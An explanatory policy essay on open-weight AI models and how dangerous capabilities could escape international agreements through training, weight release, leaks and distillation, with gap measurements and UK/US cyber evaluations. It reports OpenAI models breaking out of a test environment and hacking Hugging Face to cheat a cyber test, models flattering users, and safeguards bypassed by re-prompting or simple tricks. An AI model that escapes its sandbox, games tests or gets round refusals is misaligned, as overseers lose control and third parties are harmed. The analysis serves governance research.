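# Open-weight AI models and the number of states an AI agreement needs

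## What does it mean for a dangerous AI capability to escape an international agreement?

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it behaves, so anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service its developer runs, such as a chatbot or an API (an interface to which other programs send requests). The best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey produced with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations.

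People often call open-weight models "open source", usually inaccurately. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that open source traditionally means the code, data and methods are public as well, and many developers who publish weights keep some of these back. The weights are the part that matters for an international agreement, because they are enough to run and alter the model.

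Researchers have drafted several international agreements that would stop anyone from building AI with dangerous capabilities, or limit who has it. A dangerous capability is one that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, breaking into critical computer networks, or evading the control of the system's operators. A state that joins an agreement is a party to it, and one that stays out is a non-party. A dangerous capability escapes an agreement when someone the agreement does not restrain obtains it. This can happen because someone outside the agreement trains a model with the capability (the training route), or because the weights of a model that already has it are deliberately released to the public or leaked (the release route).

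### One model, from training to use

Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, went through every stage publicly in the summer of 2026. It is at or close behind the frontier, the group of most capable models at a given date. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the page that accompanies the download, lists 2.8 trillion parameters (another word for weights).

To build a model of this kind, developers collect and filter enormous amounts of text and images, then run the main stage of training, which Bengio and colleagues describe as weeks or months of work for tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. At this stage, the developer can stop the work, as can the government on whose territory the company or data centre sits, and states that make the chips can refuse to sell them. Proposals for agreements focus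 heavily on this stage because it is so hard to hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets its limits by the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used in a training run. The draft agreement would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10²² up. It would have banned the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

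After the main training run, developers fine-tune the model, which means training it further at a small fraction of the original cost. They do this to make it follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. While the weights are private, only the developer and any customers it allows to use its own fine-tuning service can fine-tune the model. Once the weights are published, anyone who downloads them can.

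Next, the developer decides how to give outsiders access to the model. Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July and posted the weights on 27 July (Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*). British and American government testers had examined the model before the weights came out, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The US standards agency NIST reported their finding that K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Moonshot could still have cancelled the release on 26 July, and the Chinese government could have ordered it to, but by 28 July it was too late for either to act. The programmer Willison (2026) found seven companies already selling access to the model on one marketplace on the day the 1.56-terabyte file was posted.

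Moonshot attached a licence that requires large businesses selling access to models to make a separate agreement with the company. A licence lets the developer sue violators, but it does little to stop people who are willing to ignore it. Özcan and colleagues cite Meta's open-weight models, which Chinese military users allegedly adopted although the licence forbade it.

The last stage is inference, running the trained model to get outputs. The developer of a closed model can stop inference for any user, but once a model has been downloaded, only those who control the hardware can stop it. How much control a government keeps depends on the model's size. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen standard H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory in total, which is too little to hold all of K3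 but ample for many smaller models. An engineer at the Chinese developer Zhipu similarly told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models changes little because most people lack the computing power to run them at a threatening scale.

### Why nobody can undo a release

A developer can withdraw a closed model more easily than an open-weight one. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI cannot do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, because people download it more than three million times a month and no reliable method exists to stop them using or sharing the copies. Websites that host models can take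 a file down, but Bengio and colleagues think this hinders casual misusers but does little to stop determined ones, who can find a copy that somebody stored or posted elsewhere.

Once a model's weights are public, the developer loses most of its safeguards against harmful use, as well as the power to withdraw the model. Many of these safeguards are separate from the model and work because requests pass through the developer's computers. The developer can filter what users type and what the model returns, monitor for patterns of abuse, use identity checks to keep some customers out, and patch faults after launch. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can switch off the filters, and nobody monitors their use or checks their identity. The developer can still publish a patch, but users decide whether to install it.

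Refusals are different because they are trained into the weights, so every copy of the model includes them. But people can remove them without much effort. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. NIST (2026) noted that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 might resist trick prompts better than other Chinese open-weight models, but that users who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards anyway.

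Some control may remain after a model's weights are released. If developers remove dangerous material from the data before training, the model never learns it, and fine-tuning has to teach the subject from scratch. Casper and colleagues report that such filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological risks in some experiments, but did not work in one on gpt-oss. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists watermarks and fingerprints as ways to trace an altered model to its source, but cautions that both are harder to sustain after release.

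### Breadth and depth

An agreement's breadth is the number of states it binds, and its depth is how much it requires of each. The draft by Scher and colleagues is both broad and deep. They write that a halt "must extend to all countries", and each country would have to help locate existing AI chips, put big clusters under inspection and ban some kinds of research.

The breadth problem is how many states must take part for an agreement on dangerous AI to work. Scher and colleagues think two are clearly too few. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would need perhaps a couple of years. Both figures measure how long a developer would take to catch up by training, not how fast a capability spreads when a company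 inside the agreement publishes the weights. An agreement about capabilities that already exist has to account for that spread. The draft does not, because it aims to stop superintelligence (AI far beyond humans at every cognitive task) before there are any such weights to publish.

Other proposals allow for some states staying out. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would restrict non-participants' access to the most advanced chips. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines an agreement to limit training that China and the NATO members have signed, with a few weaker but not negligible developers outside it. In Finke's representative case for withdrawal, a non-party catches up by buying enough chips to train right at the limit.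 Finke recommends letting a party leave on four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months.

Finke expects states to be less willing to join an agreement that cuts further into their sovereignty, and more likely to violate it if they do join. An agreement is therefore hardest to reach and maintain when it needs every state to take part and requires a lot from each. Whether it needs both depends on how the capability escapes.

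### The routes of escape

1. A non-party trains a model with the capability. Chip controls and export bans address this route, and it is the one Finke's withdrawal clause anticipates.
2. A party lets one of its developers publish the weights. An agreement that limits training and is silent on release leaves this open. National law has had the same gap: an American rule of January 2025 would have required licences for the weights of advanced closed models while leaving published ones alone, and Cheung and Wang note that Washington rescinded even this two days before it was due to take effect.
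3. A non-party publishes the weights. It must first have trained the model, or altered one that somebody else released. People inside the agreement can then download the file like anyone else. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, from the US government's telecommunications agency, gives the awkward consequence that a state which prohibits open weights must block websites in other countries that carry them.
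4. Weights leak, or someone steals them. When the weights of an early Meta model began to spread in 2023, the company tried to have them taken down, and a few months later it released the successor, Llama 2, openly, according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025). Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025. A thief may also keep the file private, in which case one new holder has the capability and the public does not.

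Parties to the agreement can also cheat by training models in secret. Scher and colleagues consider this as serious a threat as states outside the agreement, and much of their inspection regime is designed to detect it.

Access through a hosted service belongs to none of these routes, even when the customers live in non-party states, because the developer keeps the file. At 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company disabled them for every customer to be sure of complying, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Willison (2026) had a script sending Fable 5 a short greeting every minute or so, and it stopped getting answers at 9:59pm, less than five hours after the order. The US government lifted the restrictions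 about three weeks later, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. No government could have suspended or restored access to K3 in this way after 27 July. It could have pressed the seven companies to drop the model, but customers could have gone to another company or run it themselves.

Dangerous capabilities can still escape to a small extent through hosted access. Anthropic itself doubts that any provider can currently make a model immune to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around its safeguards. Customers can also collect a model's answers and train another model on them, a technique called distillation. Just Security's *Test Standardize Restrict Chinese AI* accuses Chinese developers of doing this with American models. A hosted service can therefore make the training route easier, though whoever takes it still has to train a model.

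### Who trains, who runs, who releases

Some argue that open weights shift the problem from who trains a model to who runs it. The reasoning comes from Scher and colleagues, who want to stop before a dangerous model exists. If a model can do catastrophic harm through inference, governments have to control inference as well as training, and those controls would be more invasive. Publishing the weights makes inference much harder to control. A closed model runs in data centres that its developer owns or rents, so a regulator has one company to deal with. Once the weights are public, anyone with the file and the hardware can run the model. If they are right, an agreement would need to include every state with suitable hardware on its soil, and each state would have to monitor what people compute.

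The main rival view is that open weights shift the problem to who releases the models. At the frontier, only a few companies can afford the training, and they are based in a handful of developer states (states whose companies or agencies can train a model with the capability in question). For now, the choice to release is largely theirs. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe*, the decision rests solely on developers' judgment, without shared standards. Özcan and colleagues add that one company can publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another thinks too dangerous to publish. Governments have begun to take an interest. Cheung and Wang report that China's Ministry of Commerce has called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026)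 considers coordination between Washington and Beijing on open-weight models technically feasible even with little trust. But *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) finds that governments which call restricting release one of the strongest possible safeguards have no clear mechanism for doing it.

Dries, in *Responsibility follows control*, objects to treating release as the only decision that counts, since the companies that build products on a model decide what it can access, and users decide whether to misuse it. The group may also grow. The number of organisations publishing open-weight models has increased faster since 2023 than the number producing closed ones, according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, although most of the models they publish may not be near the frontier. A pact among developer states would hold a capability back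 only until one of them, or somebody who had caught up, published the weights of a model that had it. Governments can still prepare defences during the preparation window, which is the time between a capability's appearance in closed models and its appearance in open-weight ones. Limits on release can lengthen that window, but they do not affect models already released.

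## Can a state outside the agreement train a dangerous model itself?

Someone has to train a model with a dangerous capability before anyone can publish or steal its weights. If an agreement stops every training run that could produce the capability, there is nothing to publish or steal. Most articles in the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in November 2025 therefore deal with training runs and the chips they need. A state that never signs can ignore those articles, so the agreement works only if such a state lacks the means to train a dangerous model.

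### What the draft restricts

The drafters would prefer to limit models' abilities, but nobody can reliably predict these before training, so the agreement limits the amount of computing instead. The ban on training starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly below what leading models used in August 2025. Before a run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must report its code, its data and an estimate of the total FLOP to a technical body. The run can start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site have approved it in writing. The two countries also form the agreement's initial governing council, and either can veto the technical body's decisions.

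Inspectors also have to find the computers. Each party would have 120 days to move every cluster above the 16-H100 limit into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, working at half their maximum speed on 8-bit numbers, would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The table applies the same assumptions to a cluster of 1,000 H100s, which Scher and colleagues are unsure governments could find.

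| Total FLOP | What the draft does above this level | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Requires approval and monitoring | 7.3 days | 2.8 hours |
| 10²³ | Bans further training of models that predate the agreement | 73 days | 28 hours |
| 10²⁴ | Bans all training | 2 years | 12 days |

The draft also restricts research, though it acknowledges that this is normally a bad idea. It cites an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that first takes 10²⁶ FLOP would fit under the 10²⁴ limit a little over four years later. A single invention can speed this up. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the FLOP needed about sevenfold. The draft therefore restricts work on more efficient general-purpose training, on training spread across many small sites, and on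 better AI chips. It does not restrict applied research, such as medical diagnosis.

### How long a partial halt would last

Scher and colleagues estimate six months for an American pause and a couple of years for a joint pause with China, citing the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Both estimates are rough, but the first is consistent with data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

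However, both countries were developing models at full speed over that period, and some of the Chinese progress drew on American work. The relevant gap is the one that would exist if the United States slowed down, as tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*. They distinguish Chinese progress made with domestic chips, talent and data from progress that relies on smuggled chips, espionage and distillation from American models. The larger the American contribution, the more an American pause would slow China too, and the further the gap would extend beyond six months.

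Catching up is also easier than overtaking. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) looks at how developers with little computing power compete with richer ones. They can copy published or leaked methods, or train on a stronger model's outputs, but both mainly help them match what others have already achieved. To get ahead, they have to find better algorithms or data themselves, and Epoch AI doubts that they do this faster than richer companies. This is somewhat reassuring if the danger is superintelligence, which nobody has built, but much less so if a closed model inside the agreement can already help a novice make a biological weapon, because then a non-party only has to catch up.

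### Why MIRI thinks a partial coalition can work

In a later post, MIRI argues that the agreement can work even if some states refuse to join, because most holdouts would not have the chips needed to train a dangerous model. Nvidia designs most AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the processors, in only a couple of plants, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Three companies, two Korean and one American, dominate the market for the fast memory the chips need. A coalition of the United States, China and their close allies could refuse to sell any of this to outsiders, whose existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete.

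MIRI adds incentives to join, such as access to the coalition's computers for useful applications and help with costs for poorer members. States that stay out would face import bans on their AI services and possibly sanctions. As a last resort, the draft lets parties sabotage or bomb the data centres of any state that is moving towards superintelligence, whether or not it has signed. So the coalition can be small partly because it relies on its members being willing to coerce other states.

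The supply argument applies strongly to a state that has to import its chips, but much less to China, which already makes some notable AI chips. MIRI treats Chinese membership as essential. It also warns that researchers could move to smaller non-parties, and that companies in party states could send forbidden work there. A non-party could also improve its algorithms until it no longer needed many chips, although MIRI expects this would take many years for a state with little computing power.

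A non-party with 1,000 H100s could repeat the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP that went into DeepSeek-R1 in about 47 days, at the speed assumed in the table. At 2025 prices those chips cost around $31 million, which most governments could afford. The full cost would be higher, because developers also run many experiments before the final training run. Epoch AI found that final runs used a minority of research computing at all three companies it examined, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. A non-party would also need skilled staff, and matching R1, which dates from January 2025, would still leave it well behind the current frontier. Chip controls therefore look able to keep the newest capabilities away from most non-parties for years, provided those states have to start from scratch.

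### Starting from a released model

States outside the agreement can start from released weights. The draft is meant to take effect before any dangerous model exists, and it acknowledges that controls on training would not be enough afterwards. Governments would then have to control inference too, even if the model's only dangerous ability were doing much of the work of AI research. Such a model could make up for a shortage of chips by finding more efficient algorithms.

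This concession matters because inference is much harder to police than training. Training across many chips requires fast connections between them, so inspectors could in principle fit slow network cables that allow inference but prevent training. Slow cables can't block harmful requests while allowing harmless ones, however. Scher and colleagues think checking for dangerous inference might become impossible if capabilities advance far enough before an agreement begins.

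In August 2025 they judged that existing models were not capable enough to substantially speed up the creation of superintelligence. But models already pose other dangers. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that in July 2026 several OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to cheat on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had switched off the models' safeguards for the test. Uren expects open-weight models to be capable of similar hacking before long.

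A state outside the agreement can avoid most of the cost of training by downloading an open-weight model. Someone else has already used the 10²⁴ or more FLOP to train it, so the state pays only for the changes it wants. Companies do this routinely, including in the United States, which has the most advanced models. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open-weight models.

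A common rule of thumb gives the cost of the changes:

FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Models read and write text in short pieces called tokens. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and these are called active parameters. For each token of fine-tuning, every active parameter takes about two operations (FLOP) to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to correct it. DeepSeek-R1 has 37 billion active parameters, so fine-tuning it takes about 2.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. Someone could therefore fine-tune it on about 45 billion tokens before reaching 10²² FLOP, which is the level at which the draft's monitoring begins and one four-hundredth of the computing that went into R1. The developers of Olmo 3, an American open model, used less than half as many tokens, about 20 billion, to teach it by example after its main training.

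The draft agreement's definition of a training run includes fine-tuning. It classes any further training of a model that predates the agreement as "post-training" and bans it above 10²³ FLOP. MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the draft keeps that lower limit. Scher and colleagues explain that between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of them with public weights. They consider it infeasible to stop people using these models but feasible to stop large modifications.

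In practice, the second half of that claim looks optimistic. The limit for R1 works out at about 450 billion tokens, and 16 unmonitored H100s could do that much computing in 73 days. They would need two years to reach the threshold at which new training is banned. R1 itself would be hard to fit on those chips, because fully retraining a model takes several times more memory than running it, but smaller models would fit. The draft's limits also apply to each run separately, and the articles on definitions and training give no rule for adding up successive runs on the same weights, so somebody could keep training a model in runs below 10²² FLOP. The technical body could close that gap inside the coalition, but none of these limits binds a non-party, which is limited only by the chips it has.

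The danger of a fine-tuned model depends mostly on the model it started from. Fine-tuning can cheaply remove refusals from a capable model or add specialist knowledge to it, but it is less certain to make a model much more capable than it was when its developer released it.

### Distillation, a shortcut that needs no weights

A non-party can also use distillation to learn from closed models without their weights, by training its own model on their answers. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the term originally referred only to training a weaker model to match the probabilities that a stronger one gave to every possible output. Companies that sell access to closed models do not reveal enough information for that, but the answers alone are useful, and any customer can collect them.

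Distillation can take very little compute. Epoch AI estimates that distilling DeepSeek-R1 takes around 4 billion tokens of text. By the rule of thumb above, training a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on that much text takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or roughly 13 hours on 16 H100s. A model of this size trained on R1's outputs scored 62.1% on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, compared with 71.5% for R1. A 1.5-billion-parameter version trained the same way scored only 33.8%.

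When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, a political dispute began over how much of China's progress comes from distillation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the company of large-scale, covert distillation of American models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were an option. Uren reports that Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, replied that he did not think distillation could account for K3's performance. Ball's view carries some extra weight because his employer competes with Moonshot and would gain from the accusation. Lambert also thought that people were overstating distillation's effect. OpenAI's Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled the company's models, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*. Other researchers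 complained that the American officials had offered no evidence, as Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*.

The evidence that distillation happens is stronger than the evidence that it explains how well Chinese models perform. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek's share was only about 150,000, which Lambert considers negligible. He estimates that the other two collected between 150 and 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model meaningfully. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* calls distillation essential to the rise of Chinese models. It cites Chinese papers, some by researchers with military ties, on how to distil reasoning and avoid detection. Those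 papers are good evidence of intent, but they don't measure how much the finished models gained.

Estimates suggest that the gain from distillation is moderate. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer get close to the frontier with several times less computing, though probably not ten times less, and describes its own evidence as patchy. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent, and pointed to original research by Chinese companies. The gain is limited partly because developers of the best models now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its own successes and failures. Lambert notes that producing these attempts takes most of the computing, and that another model's attempts cannot replace them. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that distillation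 is useful for getting reasoning started but is not the main driver of Chinese progress.

If that is right, distillation shortens the training route without removing the need for chips, and a coalition that controls chips keeps much of its advantage. The coalition could also try to cut off non-parties' access to AI models through APIs, and the draft mentions such a ban as a possible extra measure. Lambert thinks that fully preventing distillation is close to impossible, and much harder than restricting chip sales, because customers can spread their requests over many accounts. With an open-weight model, there are no accounts to close. A non-party can run the model on its own chips, collect as many answers as those chips can generate, and see the full probabilities that closed services hide.

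## How far behind the best closed models are the models anyone can download?

A state outside the agreement that builds on released weights starts at the level of the best open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was at the level closed models had reached 93 days earlier. Other estimates from the past year or so range from about three to ten months. The estimates differ because they use different tests and different rules for deciding when one model has caught up with another.

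### Turning scores into months

To measure the gap in time, researchers give open-weight and closed models the same tests, then look up when a closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, scored 337 on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model from Anthropic, had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. The gap grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model, so by 3 December it was 93 days.

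By the same method, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December 2026.

All these figures cover only levels that open-weight models have already reached. Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 368 by 3 December, and nobody knows when an open-weight model will match that. A government needs to know this if it wants to prepare before today's most advanced capabilities become downloadable.

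Epoch AI measures the gap with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models). In October 2025, it estimated that open models had trailed the best closed models by an average of about three and a half months since January 2023, and was 90% confident that the true average was between 1.1 and 5.3 months. At one point in that period, Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model. In May 2026, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since the start of the year.

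That increase is too small to show that the gap is widening. It is well within the earlier margin of error, and Epoch AI had also changed its method. For each day from January to May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date when it could plausibly have matched the best closed model. It counted a match as plausible if the open model beat the closed one in at least 5% of simulated re-runs of the scoring. If Epoch AI had required the open model's actual score to be higher, its estimate would have been six months instead of four.

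The measured gap depends even more on the choice of tests. Across 17 benchmarks, open-weight models in the first half of 2026 were 4 to 6 months behind closed models on tests with public questions, but 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private ones. These figures come from about 110 comparisons, each measuring the time from when a closed model first passed a given score to when an open-weight model did. On both sets of tests, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

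The private tests may exaggerate the gap somewhat. To keep their questions secret, some testers run the Chinese models through other companies instead of the developers' own services, and faults in those companies' set-ups occasionally lower the scores. OpenAI also had some access to FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, which could have helped its closed models.

### The British cyber tests

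General scores are a poor guide to any particular danger. The most detailed comparison for a dangerous capability comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), with earlier closed models.

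AISI first gave the models 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out how software operates without seeing its source code. Of these, 18 needed only a general technical background, 25 were for someone with one to three years' experience in cybersecurity, 19 were for practitioners with up to ten years' experience and 8 were for experts. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models from four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

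The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier of cyber capability even when it was new.

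AISI therefore put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The open-weight models were also much cheaper to run at their developers' advertised prices. The last column of the table below gives the average cost of tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Pair | Model | One 100-million-token network attack | One narrow task |
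|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | $85 | $15.17 |
| 1 | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | $46 | $6.12 |
| 2 | Claude Opus 4.5 (closed) | $85 | $12.50 |
| 2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro (open-weight) | $1.19 | $0.28 |

Safeguards hardly interfered. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, and AISI got past this by asking again a few times.

AISI gives more weight to the narrow tasks than to the simulated networks because it has fewer networks. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimates them slightly.

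*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, also found that the model's cyber capabilities were level with those of Opus 4.6.

### Kimi K3 and the hardest exploits

The two institutes tested Kimi K3 together and published their results on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot posted the weights. One of their tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model has to build the most powerful exploit it can, meaning a program that uses the flaw to attack. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76%.

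The difference was largest at the top of the scale, where an exploit lets the attacker run any code on the target. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that the leading models produced such exploits for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and K3 for none. In the simulated network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading models.

However, K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. An attacker needs only one success, and at K3's rate, ten independent attempts would have about a 65% chance of producing at least one. That estimate is rough because the sample is small, and on a real network the failed attempts might alert the defenders. Still, the institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone gives it access.

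The testers had also switched off the closed models' external safeguards to see the most those models could do. Ordinary customers face those safeguards, whereas K3 helped with offensive operations without any modification. So for a would-be attacker, the practical gap between K3 and a closed model is smaller than the scores suggest.

K3 does much better on general tests than on these cyber tests. The Decoder suggests that distillation may be the reason. If Moonshot trained K3 on answers from Anthropic's models, as American officials allege, those answers would have included little advanced hacking, because Anthropic's filters block it. This explanation is plausible but unproven. GLM-5.2 shows the opposite pattern. CAISI rated it level with a model from December 2025 overall and with one from February 2026 on cyber capabilities.

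### Why the estimates differ

Public tests make open-weight models look better than they are. Developers can train their models on the published questions, deliberately or by accident. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 91% on GPQA, whose questions are public. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's.

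Practice explains only part of the difference. Tests also reveal little about how good models compare once they all score above 90%. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, deals with this by using different tests for each generation of models and scoring each model relative to the best result at the time.

Longer tasks may widen the gap too, as they did in AISI's study, but the evidence is mixed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI models can complete, with length defined by the time a human would need. Mozilla, which campaigns for open source software, estimates a lag of 4.4 months, no longer than on many short tests. It also estimates that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, which allows a conversion from months to capability:

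ratio of task lengths = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time) = 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

At any given time, closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can. If the doubling time for task length fell to three months, the same lag would mean tasks 2.8 times as long. The gap in what the models can do can therefore grow even if the lag in months stays the same.

Progress at the frontier also comes in jumps. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in cyber capability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before that jump, and AISI declined to predict whether later open-weight models would make the same jump. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model for hacking by October, was six to seven months behind.

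Such jumps make extrapolation risky. In mid-2026, Dborin forecast in *Prediction* that an open-weight model would reach the frontier on 3 December. On that day, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days.

We can't infer much about biological weapons from any of this. AISI says its results do not support inferences about other capabilities. Developers can have a model practise hacking millions of times because a computer can check whether an exploit works, but checking a laboratory procedure requires a laboratory. Developers can also filter dangerous biology out of the training data. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions, and it answered more of them than American models did. CAISI recorded whether the model answered and in how much detail, but did not check whether the answers were right.

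### A preparation window nobody has promised

For an agreement, the gap matters mainly because it gives time to prepare before anyone can download a model with the same capabilities. For example, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own, and gave access only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. It also reports that by the end of September GLM-5.3 had strong capabilities of the same kind, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. Fasano, Fleischer and their colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but the gap of about five months they describe is not far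 from Barry's estimate.

Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they install the fix, and publishing the fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. Defenders who start late in the window may still be distributing fixes when attackers get a model that can turn those fixes into exploits.

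The window is also longer for some states than for others. Most estimates measure it from the closed model's public release, but developers may have had a private model at that level for some time before then. A government that learns of a capability before release has longer to prepare than these estimates suggest. A government with no access to the closed model lacks the best tool for finding its own weaknesses and may not know what to expect. States could reduce this inequality by agreeing to share warnings and give one another's defenders early access, which would be a much smaller commitment than a limit on training.

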